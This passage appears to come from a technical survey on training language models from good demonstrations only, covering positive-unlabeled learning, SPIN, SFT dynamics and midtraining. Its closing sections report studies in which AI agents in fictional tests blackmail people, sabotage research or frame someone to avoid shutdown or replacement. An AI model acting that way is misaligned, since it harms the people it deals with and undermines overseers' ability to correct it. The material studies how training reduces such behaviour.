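The derivation treats the labelled positives as representative of all positives, which is justified if they are a random sample, meaning that every good output has the same chance f of being labelled. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, show that under this assumption, a classifier trained to tell labelled examples from unlabelled ones can also estimate whether an example is good. Dividing its estimated probability of a label by f gives the probability that the example is good, so the cutoff moves from 0.5 to 0.5f. If a fifth of good outputs have labels, the classifier should accept anything that scores above 0.1.

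People who write demonstrations do not sample good answers at random. Suppose half of all good answers resemble A and half resemble B, and the labelled data include 38 per cent of the A-like answers but only 2 per cent of the B-like ones. The labelled fraction of all good answers, f, is then 0.2. Dividing each group's rate by 0.2 gives an A-like answer a "probability" of 1.9 of being good and a B-like answer 0.1, although both are certainly good. The classifier rejects B-like answers because their score of 0.02 is below the cutoff of 0.1.

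Hand-picking can also hide false acceptance, because a classifier accepts clear, typical answers more often than good outputs in general. In the earlier case, the classifier might accept 90 per cent of the demonstrations but only 80 per cent of all good outputs. The table shows the false acceptance rate under each assumption.

| Share of good outputs among the unlabelled (π) | If it accepts 90% of all good outputs | If it accepts 80% of all good outputs |
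|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 40% |
| 0.80 | impossible | 30% |

A developer who knows that π is 0.75 and treats the demonstrations as typical would report a rate of 10 per cent when the true rate is 40 per cent.

The same bias affects data from users. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, consider a chatbot that records when users copy an answer. Copying suggests approval, but people often copy useful facts and rarely copy a line of friendly conversation, however much they like it. Wang and colleagues simulated such feedback on three datasets for which they knew the true preferences, then trained reward models, which score responses.

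On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, a reward model that treated every answer that had not been copied as bad explained 55 per cent of the variation in the true preferences. The method of Kiryo and colleagues explained 65 per cent, and a method that also estimated each answer's chance of being copied explained 79 per cent. On HelpSteer, a helpfulness dataset, the figures were 12, 28 and 31 per cent. Correcting for uneven labelling helped on both datasets, but the correction's theoretical guarantee holds only if the estimated chances are right. Applying the same correction to demonstrations would require estimating the chance that a writer would have chosen each acceptable answer, and developers normally keep no record of the answers that writers left out.

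### When a robot starts to succeed

Robotics researchers encountered the problem of good samples being treated as bad when they trained robots to imitate experts. In generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, a classifier called a discriminator learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the robot's. The robot receives more reward when the discriminator scores its behaviour as more like the expert's. Early in training, the robot mostly fails, so treating all its attempts as bad does little harm.

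Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, point out that once many of the robot's attempts succeed, the discriminator still has to separate them from the expert's. It can do so only through irrelevant details such as the lighting, so successful behaviour earns little reward. Xu and Denil instead treated the expert's behaviour as positive and the robot's as unlabelled, and trained the discriminator with the non-negative formula. On robot manipulation tasks, this did much better than a strengthened version of the adversarial method. However, the formula needs a value for π, and the true share of successful attempts rises as the robot improves.

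Recorded data raise the same issue. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) used thousands of stored attempts by a simulated robot arm as unlabelled data. On a block-sliding task, giving every unlabelled moment a reward of zero led to a score of 58. A learned discriminator that still counted the unlabelled data as bad scored 173, and the positive-unlabeled version scored 214. Copying the demonstrations alone scored 181, and training with the true rewards scored 312. The demonstrations were a random selection of the successful attempts, which is close to what the theory assumes and more favourable than hand-picking.

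Other work tries to learn the limits on behaviour directly. In Peng and Billard's *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024), a robot arm has to reach a target without entering forbidden regions that nobody has described to it. An expert demonstrates safe paths. If the robot finds a shorter path than the expert's, it has probably crossed a forbidden region, but it is unclear where, so the positions along that path serve as unlabelled data.

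The method marks an unlabelled position as forbidden if it is more than a chosen distance from the nearest demonstrated positions, then trains a classifier on the demonstrated and forbidden positions. It doesn't assume random labelling, which Peng and Billard consider unrealistic for many tasks. The distance has the same role as the width in a one-class method. If it is zero, nearly every position the expert did not visit becomes forbidden. Peng and Billard acknowledge that choosing the distance is difficult, because infinitely many boundaries fit the same demonstrations.

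With obstacles in three dimensions, the learned boundary covered 94 per cent of the truly forbidden region, and the robot broke the real constraint in under 1 per cent of its steps. But the method achieved this through a great deal of false rejection, since more than half of the region that the classifier ruled out was actually allowed. That is a small problem for a robot that needs only one safe path, but a language model that learned its limits this way would lose many acceptable answers.

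### The language model's own sample as the loser

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applies the simplest form of this contrast to language models. The method, SPIN, starts with a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. The model writes a new answer to each prompt, and each preference pair has the demonstration as the chosen answer and the new answer as the rejected one. Training raises the probability of the demonstration, relative to the previous version of the model, more than that of the new answer. The updated model then writes new answers for another round.

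One SPIN pair is about the most popular form of transport for commuters in Southampton. The demonstration names the bus as historically the most popular, but includes an admission of having no current data. The model's sample gives exact percentages for cars and public transport. If those figures are invented, rejecting the sample teaches the model something useful. But SPIN rejects the sample because the model wrote it, so it would also reject an honest answer from the model.

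Chen and colleagues used SPIN to train a seven-billion-parameter model on 50,000 demonstrations from a dataset already used to fine-tune it. The model's average score on standard tests rose from 58.14 to 63.16, and its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, rose from 5.94 to 6.78. Further supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of data brought no improvement or lowered the scores. Contrasting the demonstrations with the model's own samples therefore produced gains that further imitation did not. SPIN's results were comparable to those of a model trained on 62,000 additional preference pairs.

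These tests measure the quality of single answers, not how much of the acceptable set the model still covers. In the sky example, suppose every demonstration is A and the model samples with the original probabilities. In 30 per cent of the pairs, the rejected answer is also A, so the pair has no effect. In 50 per cent, it is C, D or E, and training rightly makes a bad answer less likely. In the remaining 20 per cent, it is B, so two in seven of the pairs that have an effect penalise a good answer.

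More rounds do not correct this mistake. Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN reaches its optimum only when the model's distribution of answers matches that of the demonstrations, which is also the optimum for supervised fine-tuning. If A is the only demonstration, that optimum gives A all the probability. Pairing A with C does lower the probability of a near miss that a one-class method would probably have accepted, but SPIN cannot distinguish C, which is wrong, from B, which is merely different.

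The contrast between the samples and the demonstrations also becomes less informative as the two grow more alike. In their work on memory replay, Peng and Billard describe how training pushes the same positions towards both labels when a robot's paths nearly retrace the expert's. Noise can then make the classifier forget limits it has already learned. To counter this, they keep some of the positions that looked most clearly forbidden in earlier rounds.

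SPIN can also become unstable. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) started it from a different fine-tuned model. The model's MT-Bench score rose from 5.37 to 6.16 after the first round, then fell to 3.29 after the second. Chen and colleagues saw steady gains, so this collapse is not inevitable, but developers cannot count on repeated rounds to help.

### Learning a score from the same contrast

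Zeng and colleagues train a separate reward model to score demonstrations above the language model's own samples. They then use the reward model to improve the language model, and repeat both steps with new samples. Reward model training still treats a good sample as worse than a demonstration. In the next step, though, the language model's samples are compared with one another, so a good one can score higher than a worse one and become more likely. If the reward model has learned what makes an answer good, it can give B a high score even though no demonstration contains it.

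On MT-Bench, this method scored 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two, and did not collapse as SPIN did. In a separate test on summaries, the demonstrations came from a model almost seven times larger than the one being trained. The smaller model's summaries beat the larger model's in 24 per cent of comparisons after supervised fine-tuning alone and in 33 per cent after training with the learned reward.

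The reward model learned some distinctions better than others. On a benchmark of answer pairs, its accuracy rose over two rounds from 37 to 80 per cent on ordinary chat and from 74 to 88 per cent on reasoning. On safety it fell from 62 to 49 per cent, about the level of guessing. A likely reason is that the model could learn only from differences between the demonstrations and the samples, and because the demonstrations were general conversations, those differences had little to do with safety.

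*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) limits which differences between demonstrations and the model's samples can affect the reward. Its method, PARED, describes each response by eight numbers, which cover its length, its topics, and another language model's scores for its helpfulness and harmlessness. A discriminator learns to tell demonstrations from samples using only these numbers, and its estimate of how much a response resembles a demonstration determines the reward. A good sample is labelled "not a demonstration" in the discriminator's training, but it still gets a high reward if its eight numbers look like those of a demonstration.

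Wiliński and colleagues used 4,000 demonstrations that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had written for adults and for children. A language model judged how often each trained version of a small model beat the original, not counting ties.

| Training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% |
| DPO alone, with the model's own samples as rejected | 46.9% |
| SFT, then DPO with the model's own samples as rejected | 82.0% |
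| SFT, then reward for the helpfulness and harmlessness scores alone | 73.8% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% |

The fall to 73.8 per cent suggests that PARED learned something from the demonstrations beyond "more helpful and more harmless is better". But with a model from another family, PARED reached only 61.8 per cent, while rewarding the two scores directly after SFT gave 75.9. The comparison also doesn't test good examples alone, because the scores depend on what the scoring model has already learned about helpfulness and harm. In the sky example, A and C have the same length and topic, so only the helpfulness score could separate them.

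PARED also shows why the samples have to stay up to date. The discriminator that Wiliński and colleagues first fitted gave longer responses higher scores. When they froze it, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator scored the model's responses as more typical of the demonstrations than the demonstrations themselves in about 92 per cent of comparisons, but the win rate was 58.1 per cent. Retraining the discriminator on recent samples kept the average response near 648 tokens and gave a win rate of 85.8 per cent, the figure in the table.

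With retraining, the discriminator could barely tell the two kinds of response apart by the end, and its reward carried little further information. Wiliński and colleagues note that this weakening is built into the method. When the samples are good, a weak discriminator is better than one that keeps finding irrelevant differences. But training also stops improving the model once the eight numbers match, even if the responses still contain errors that those numbers do not capture.

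### Letting a good sample win

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, take "unlabelled" more literally and do not assume that an unlabelled answer is bad. A small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher", which answers each prompt once. The teacher's answer is the positive example, and the student then writes several unlabelled answers of its own. The student scores each of these using the teacher's answer as a reference, and training shifts probability towards those with higher scores, so several good answers can become more likely at once.

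Kou and colleagues compared this with ordinary DPO on single pairs, which always treats the teacher's answer as better than the student's. They used a language model to judge how often each student's solutions to mathematical problems beat those of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The results for a student from the Qwen2.5 family were as follows.

| Training | Counting and probability | Geometry |
|---|---|---|
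| SFT | 53.3% | 61.3% |
| SFT, then more SFT on teacher answers | 55.8% | 67.8% |
| SFT, then DPO with the student's answer always rejected | 46.2% | 45.7% |
| SFT, then the student's ranking of its own answers | 57.8% | 72.4% |

Always rejecting the student's answer did worse than not using its answers at all. Such rejection is especially harmful in mathematics, where a student that already solves many of the problems will often have a correct solution rejected just because it differs from the teacher's. The experiment does not show that this caused the worse result, since the methods also differ in how many samples they use and how they update the model.

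Ranking the student's answers avoids the automatic penalty on B, but the labels then come from the student's own judgement. If the student scores C as highly as B, training will make both more likely. Seeing the teacher's answer, A, should help the student judge, since B agrees with it and C contradicts it, but A doesn't provide a label for either.

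## Supervised fine-tuning on good examples: what it raises and what it fails to lower

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the standard way to train on demonstrations, also changes the probability of responses that are not in the demonstrations. Each change depends on how likely the response already was and how closely it resembles a demonstration, neither of which reliably indicates whether the response is acceptable.

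### One demonstration, five responses

For a prompt x and a demonstration with tokens y₁ to y_L, SFT minimises the loss

−Σₗ log p(yₗ | x, y₁, …, yₗ₋₁).

Each term in the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to one demonstrated token, given the prompt and the demonstration's earlier tokens. Training repeatedly computes the gradient, which measures how small changes to the model's parameters would affect the loss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss.

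For a single choice between candidates, softmax makes the log-probability of the demonstrated candidate equal to its own logit minus log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). If the logits can move independently, a step of size η therefore changes them by

η(1 − p) for the demonstrated candidate and −ηpⱼ for every other candidate j,

where p is the demonstrated candidate's current probability. The upward push shrinks as p approaches one, and each downward push is proportional to the probability of the candidate it affects.

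In the blue sky example, A is the demonstration and the candidates are whole responses. One step of size 1 raises the logit of A by 0.70 and lowers the logits of B, C, D and E by 0.20, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The table shows the resulting probabilities.

| | Before training | After one step | After five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (demonstrated) | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| B (good, never shown) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
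| C (near miss) | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| D (plainly bad) | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| E (gibberish) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Validity | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Diversity | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.61 |

False acceptance falls quickly, but SFT makes the unseen good answer (B) less likely along with the near miss (C). In the first step, B loses 30 per cent of its probability and C loses 37 per cent. C falls further only because it started out more likely.

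With enough steps, A would end up with nearly all the probability, unless the data also contained demonstrations of B.

### What a shared opening does for a near miss

A real model generates a sentence one token at a time, so a near miss can gain probability from the tokens it shares with a good example. A and C both begin "Air scatters". Suppose the model starts with "Air" with a probability of 0.6, always continues with "scatters", then chooses "blue" or "red", after which the rest of the sentence is fixed. Training on A makes "Air" more likely as the first word, which raises the probability of C, and makes "blue" more likely as the third, which lowers it.

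If "blue" and "red" start equally likely, the loss outweighs the gain and C falls to 0.19, as before. But if the model already prefers "blue" by 19 to 1, C starts at 0.030, and training pushes "red" down only weakly because it is already unlikely. After two steps of size 1 at both positions, C has risen to 0.033, while B, which begins with a different word, has fallen from 0.20 to 0.10. C then falls back below 0.030 by the fifth step, because the probability of "Air" has less room to rise while that of "red" keeps falling. A demonstration can thus temporarily make a sentence that contradicts it more likely, while making a sentence that agrees with it less likely.

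### What shared weights pull up

The logits in a neural network also depend on the same weights. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe the effect of training on one response on the log-probability of another as approximately

step size × normalisation × similarity × push.

The push is the set of logit changes given above. Similarity measures how much a weight change that moves the logits for one response also moves the logits for the other. Normalisation keeps the probabilities summing to one. The same effect appears in handwritten-digit classifiers, where training on an image of a 4 also makes the network more likely to label an image of a 9 as a 4.

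Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, had already observed something similar in a language model. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small base model from Meta, on only the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preference pairs, and measured the probability of both preferred and dispreferred responses during training. Both rose together, and some dispreferred responses ended up more likely than preferred ones.

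Hong and colleagues attribute this rise to the loss, which has no term that penalises rejected responses. Softmax lowers the probability of every alternative when it raises that of the target, but here that effect was too weak to cancel the increase from features the two kinds of response shared. Some of that increase was desirable, since a base model has to learn to write dialogue. Some dispreferred responses are also acceptable, so not all of the rise counts as false acceptance.

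Ren and Sutherland tracked more kinds of response for longer. They fine-tuned six models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 demonstrations from either the same Anthropic dataset or UltraFeedback. They also prepared a range of other responses to 500 of the training prompts. They measured the probability of each response every 25 updates, much as Hamdan and Yuret did with right and wrong science answers.

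| Response to the training prompt | Probability during SFT |
|---|---|
| The demonstration | Rises throughout |
| The dispreferred response from the same pair | Rises slightly, then falls |
| ChatGPT's rewording of the demonstration | Rises slightly, then falls |
| A good answer to a question outside the training data | Rises slightly, then falls |
| The demonstration's words in random order | Falls throughout |
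| A good answer to another training question | Rises throughout, but more slowly than the demonstration |

In one run the average log-probability of the demonstrations rose from about −130 to −90, making a typical demonstration roughly 10¹⁷ times as likely. The scrambled text shows the general downward pressure because it resembles the demonstration too little to become more likely along with it. When Ren and Sutherland trained on the dispreferred responses instead, rewordings of those responses kept more of their probability than rewordings of the preferred ones. This supports the idea that similarity to the trained response causes the early rise.

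They explain the later fall by saying that the upward pull weakens once the demonstration is likely, so the downward pressure dominates. This seems incomplete, because in their formula both come from the same push, and a smaller push alone would weaken them equally. The balance between them must also change. The "Air scatters" example suggests one way this can happen: the model first learns what the responses share, and further training then mainly affects where they differ.

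Similarity in this sense has little to do with meaning. Ren and Sutherland found that all the responses written by ChatGPT counted as very similar to one another, whatever their content, perhaps because they use the same phrases. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, suggests that the early rise in the probability of so many related responses helps explain why SFT alone is often not enough to align a model, since SFT makes these responses more likely regardless of subtle differences in how well they fit the developer's aims.

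### Answers borrowed from other questions

The last row of the table is the most worrying for false acceptance. One prompt in the experiment asks how to remove the smell of cigarettes from a room, and the borrowed answer invites the user to look at next month's game release schedule. Training never pairs the two, but it raises the probability of that answer after its own prompt. Because the weights are shared, some of this increase carries over to the question about cigarettes. Good answers from outside the training data don't get this additional increase, and their probability eventually falls.

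Ren and Sutherland propose that this is one way fine-tuning increases hallucination, as a model may answer one question with phrases or facts that belong to another. Ren gives the example of a request for code that calculates an F1 score, a measure of accuracy. The model tries to import a function called "fscore" from a well-known library. The library has no such function, but the name could come from informal discussions of the F1 score that the model saw in pretraining.

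The link to hallucination is still a hypothesis. The experiment tracks the probability of fixed strings, and a string can become many times more likely and still almost never appear. The risk is greater when two prompts are alike, such as questions about two similar medicines, because a sentence borrowed from one answer is then plausible in the other.

### Changing the weight of each token

Some researchers think the logarithm in the loss is part of the reason SFT generalises poorly. Li, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Beyond Log Likelihood* that the usual loss suits training from scratch better than fine-tuning, where the model already has relevant knowledge and the demonstrations may be long and noisy. If p is the probability the model assigns to a demonstrated token, the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so the loss gives a lot of weight to tokens with low probability.

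Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, cancel this weighting by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability. Their method outperformed standard SFT on several difficult benchmarks. The method changes how much the model learns from each token, but within a single choice it scales every logit change by the same factor. In the sky example, with whole responses as candidates, all five changes would be 0.3 times as large, and B and C would still fall together.

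### When the best fit gives wrong answers

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a learner should try to make the demonstrations as likely as possible. It requires only that the learner give one correct answer to each question. In this setup, the learner has a list of hypotheses about which answers are correct. The demonstrator always gives a correct answer but may choose among the correct ones in any way.

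One of their cases resembles that of Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, in which two sets share only the demonstrated item. Suppose a question has 100 correct answers under one hypothesis and 101 under the true one. Maximum likelihood selects the hypothesis that makes the data most probable, which is the one with the smaller set if the learner assumes that the demonstrator chooses evenly among the correct answers. The learner then chooses evenly from the wrong set and is right only 1 per cent of the time.

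In general, it is right 1/s of the time, where s is the size of the smaller set. More data strengthens the mistake. After 1,000 demonstrations, the data are about 21,000 times as probable under the wrong hypothesis as under the true one. The mistake comes from applying the size principle to a demonstrator who does not choose at random.

A learner that can produce any distribution avoids this error by repeating the demonstrated answer, but its answers to new questions may be unconstrained. In another case from Joshi and colleagues, the possible answers are 0 and 1. Under one hypothesis only 0 is ever correct, and under the other both answers are always correct. If every demonstration is 0, a learner can fit the data perfectly and still answer 1 to every new question, because the demonstrations don't rule out the second hypothesis.

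Neither case closely resembles a language model. A language model does not spread its answers evenly over a set, and its response to a new question depends on pretraining and shared weights. But the two cases do show that fitting correct demonstrations well does not guarantee correct answers. Joshi and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood works well if the demonstrator's way of choosing answers belongs to a small known class. To rely on this result, a developer would need to know how the writers choose among correct answers, as well as what makes an answer correct.

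### A learner that hedges

The alternative that Joshi and colleagues propose starts by giving each hypothesis a weight of 1. For each question, the learner scores every possible answer by adding up the weights of the hypotheses under which it is correct, then gives the answer with the highest score. It then sees a demonstration and updates the weights, without being told whether its own answer was right.

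| Demonstration under the hypothesis | Learner's answer under the hypothesis | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct or wrong | 0 |
| Correct | Correct | Unchanged |
| Correct | Wrong | Doubled |

In the case with 100 and 101 answers, the shared answer starts with a total of 2 and every other answer with 1. The learner gives the shared answer immediately and never makes a mistake, although it never finds out which hypothesis is true.

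The guarantee follows from the total weight, which cannot grow. Since the learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, the demonstration has no more weight behind it than the learner's answer. The weight added by doubling is therefore no greater than the weight removed from hypotheses that accept the learner's answer but not the demonstration. The true hypothesis always accepts the demonstration, so it stays in play, and its weight doubles every time the learner is wrong. After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which cannot exceed the initial total |R|, the number of hypotheses. Hence

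M ≤ log₂ |R|.

With a million hypotheses, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. If the questions are a random sample, a number of demonstrations roughly proportional to log |R| / ε is enough to keep the error rate on new questions below ε.

This method also compares the learner's answer with the demonstration, but more carefully than SPIN, which treats the model's own sample as worse even when both are good. If the learner answers B, the demonstration is A, and both are good, the true hypothesis accepts both and keeps its weight.

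This approach is hard to scale to large models. If every setting of a billion 32-bit parameters counts as a hypothesis, the bound allows 32 billion mistakes, which doesn't help a developer with a few thousand demonstrations. Storing a separate weight for each hypothesis would also be impossible. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version for language models as an open problem. Their aim is also narrower than covering the acceptable set, since a learner that always gave the same correct answer to each prompt would satisfy it.

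### Returning several answers

When demonstrators make mistakes, a learner that can give only one answer may need far more data. In *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, Chakraborty and Ma (2026) study what changes if the learner can return several answers at test time and only the best one counts. The learner still trains on one demonstration per sampled question.

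In the simplest example, a question has two possible answers, only one of which is correct, and the demonstrator gives the correct one with probability 1/2 + 2ε. If ε is 0.01, the demonstrator is right 52 per cent of the time. A learner that has to choose one answer must detect this slight preference, which takes on the order of 1/ε², or 10,000, demonstrations. A learner that may return two answers needs no demonstrations, because it can give both.

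More generally, Chakraborty and Ma prove that letting the learner return two or more answers instead of one reduces the worst-case number of demonstrations it needs from the order of 1/ε² to 1/ε, where ε is how far the learner may fall short of the demonstrator. If the learner returns k answers and there are N hypotheses, the dependence on N also improves, from log N to log N / log k. This second improvement can disappear if the learner must match the demonstrator under every hypothesis at once.

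These gains depend on having a way to pick out the best answer, such as a program that tests each proposed piece of code. In the example with two answers, one of those returned is always wrong, so if a chatbot showed the user one at random, half of its responses would be false acceptances.

### Early and late in training

The main error SFT produces depends on how long it runs. Ren and Sutherland had ChatGPT rewrite each demonstration in two ways. One version kept the meaning and changed the words, like B, and the other kept the format and changed the meaning, like C. During SFT, the model usually gave the version with the changed meaning a higher probability, which Ren and Sutherland take as a sign that it learns format more than meaning. Part of the difference may have existed before fine-tuning, but SFT did not reverse it.

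Early in training, the larger risk is false acceptance. SFT is good at suppressing gibberish because text that looks nothing like the demonstrations loses probability from the start. But bad answers that closely resemble a good one can gain probability from the features they share with it.

After many passes over the same data, acceptable rewordings lose probability to the exact demonstrations, so false rejection becomes the larger risk. Ren and Sutherland also found that longer SFT made the models' predictions more concentrated, which strengthens the squeezing effect in later preference training. False acceptance also persists, because borrowed answers keep gaining probability.

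More good data can correct one of these errors more easily than the other. A demonstration of B directly raises B. Another demonstration of A lowers C only where the two differ, at the choice between "blue" and "red", and this effect weakens as "red" becomes less likely.

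## How demonstrations carry over to situations they do not cover

Most user prompts do not appear in the fine-tuning data. A model's response to them depends on the general rule it has learned from the demonstrations, and the same demonstrations usually fit more than one rule. The pretraining prior partly determines which rule the model learns, and reasons given in the demonstrated responses can narrow the choice further. Several experiments from 2026 improved behaviour in new situations by changing the prior or the reasons, without marking any response as bad.

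### One set of examples, two rules

Suppose every demonstration expresses a taste in cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. The demonstrations fit a general preference for affordable things, a general preference for American things, and a mere liking for certain cheeses. For any two rules R and S, Bayesian reasoning gives

odds of R over S after training = odds before × Πᵢ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, R) / P(yᵢ | xᵢ, S),

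where yᵢ is the demonstrated response to prompt xᵢ. If both rules make each response equally likely, every factor is 1. More demonstrations of the same kind then change nothing, and the initial odds decide how the model generalises.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, changed those initial odds deliberately. A model spec is a document that sets out how a developer wants a model to behave, and midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The researchers wrote one spec that justified the cheese preferences by affordability and another that justified them by loyalty to America. They generated a varied collection of documents discussing each spec and trained a separate copy of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on each collection. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

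The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but given general fine-tuning without the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly. The demonstrations therefore strengthened the values, but the documents determined which value the model learned from them.

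Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how strongly such documents shape a model's behaviour. Their models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. One set of documents describes dispatchers who minimise cost, and another describes dispatchers who follow a charter that ignores price. Both rules select the same crew in all 8,192 demonstrations. The 110-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air was then tested on new cases where the rules disagreed. It followed the charter 90 per cent of the time after training on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time after training on the cost documents.

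Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2 per cent, with cases where the rules conflict and the response goes against the documents. Despite 190 million tokens of midtraining, charter-following fell from 90 to 13 per cent, and choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92 to 46 per cent.

The formula suggests why so few examples can have a large effect. If a dispatcher obeys its rule 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks the crew that the other rule favours, each new example multiplies the odds by nine. Five of them multiply the odds by 59,049, while the 8,028 ambiguous ones leave them unchanged. Fine-tuning does not calculate odds, and the 46 per cent figure shows that the documents kept some influence. But the calculation explains why the number of demonstrations matters less than whether they include cases where the rules disagree.

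All 164 examples were presented as responses to imitate. They could provide evidence against a rule because each voyage has only one right crew, so showing that crew also shows that the others are wrong. An open question, such as why the sky is blue, has more than one right answer, so showing one does not exclude other answers.

### What the model falls back on

A gap in the demonstrations seems to explain a well-known failure of Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, the model works as an agent that reads emails and uses tools, and discovers that it could protect its goals or avoid a shutdown by doing something unethical. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports a blackmail rate of up to 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4. The data meant to teach these models good conduct was almost entirely ordinary chat, without tool use.

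*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer account of this work, argues that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued the story as its pretraining text would suggest. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied mainly to the Claude character.

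The researchers then changed the prior directly by training a base model on 14 million tokens of invented stories about well-behaved AIs before ordinary chat fine-tuning. The stories did not target blackmail or the other tests, but misbehaviour fell significantly. A larger collection, which also included documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes Claude's values and character, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

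### Declining a shortcut and explaining why

Kutasov and colleagues had first tried demonstrating good behaviour in situations like the tests. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios, sampled the model's own responses and had a language model discard every transcript in which the agent took the unethical shortcut. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts reduced its average rate of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime only from 22 to 15 per cent.

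For the next datasets, the researchers added a temporary instruction while sampling the responses and removed it before training. The most effective instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to oppose deception, and to argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. The agent declined the shortcut with or without the instruction, but with it the agent also discussed its obligations, noting for example that changing performance data would falsify records. These reasons appeared in the visible response because hidden reasoning was turned off.

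| Fine-tuning data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|
| No additional data | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of the model declining shortcuts | 15% |
| About the same amount, with better ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| About 85 million tokens with better ethical reasoning | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of ethical advice to users | About 1% |
| Ethical advice without the final rewriting step | 19% |

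In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. To create this dataset, Claude wrote a prompt based on a section of the constitution, improved it, drafted an answer and rewrote the answer with that section in view. Without the prompt improvement step, the rate rose only to 2 per cent, which was within the margin of error. Without the final rewrite, it rose to 19 per cent, almost as high as with no additional data.

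About 3 million tokens of advice data worked as well as the 85-million-token set, even though the larger set closely resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on close copies of a test can stop the tested behaviour without fixing its cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such copies, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

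All of these datasets contained only good examples, so the improvements from 15 to 3 per cent and from 19 to 1 per cent came from making those examples richer.

Judgements about bad responses were used in preparing the training data, when a model discarded transcripts and Claude improved its drafts. Each draft and its rewritten version would have made a natural preference pair, but Kutasov and colleagues trained only on the rewritten version. A good response can also describe what is bad. After training on the advice data, the model responded to one blackmail test by discussing blackmail as the first of five options, explaining why it was wrong and accepting the shutdown.

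This kind of contrast is more precise than a bare demonstration. If A read "Air scatters blue light more than red light, not the other way round", it would count against C without counting against B. A model could learn from the added words that the order of the colours matters, even though no response carries a negative label.

The experiments do not fully separate the effect of reasons from the effect of training on text that was new to the model. The first 10,000 transcripts were sampled from the model itself, so many of their tokens were already likely, and likely tokens produce only small gradients in SFT. The rewritten responses probably differed more from what the model would have said anyway. Some of the benefit may have come from this difference, regardless of what the new text said.

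### Teaching the rules before the examples

Li and colleagues also tested their method on agents that face replacement. Their spec discussed why fear of termination can distort judgement and why good ends do not justify harmful means. The fine-tuning data were short conversations that followed the spec, but the tests were long tasks in which the agent had to discover the temptation for itself.

| Training | Misbehaviour, Qwen2.5-32B | Misbehaviour, Qwen3-32B |
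|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| SFT on conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then SFT | 5% | 7% |

With the documents, models also needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach a given result, depending on the model and the type of demonstration. However, when Li and colleagues increased the fine-tuning data to as many as 80,000 samples, demonstrations with reasoning eventually worked as well on Qwen3-32B without the documents. Both approaches brought misbehaviour close to zero, so the test could no longer distinguish them. On that model at least, the documents seem mainly to have reduced the number of demonstrations needed, rather than taught the model something it could not learn from demonstrations.

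The evidence is mixed on whether the documents should explain the rules. Li and colleagues compared a spec that only listed five rules with one that also explained each rule and one that added detailed subrules. Both additions improved behaviour. With the rules alone, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted them to excuse harm in 20 per cent of cases. Subrules reduced this to 12 per cent and explanations to 2 per cent. But in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found little difference between models trained on the same rules with and without reasons.

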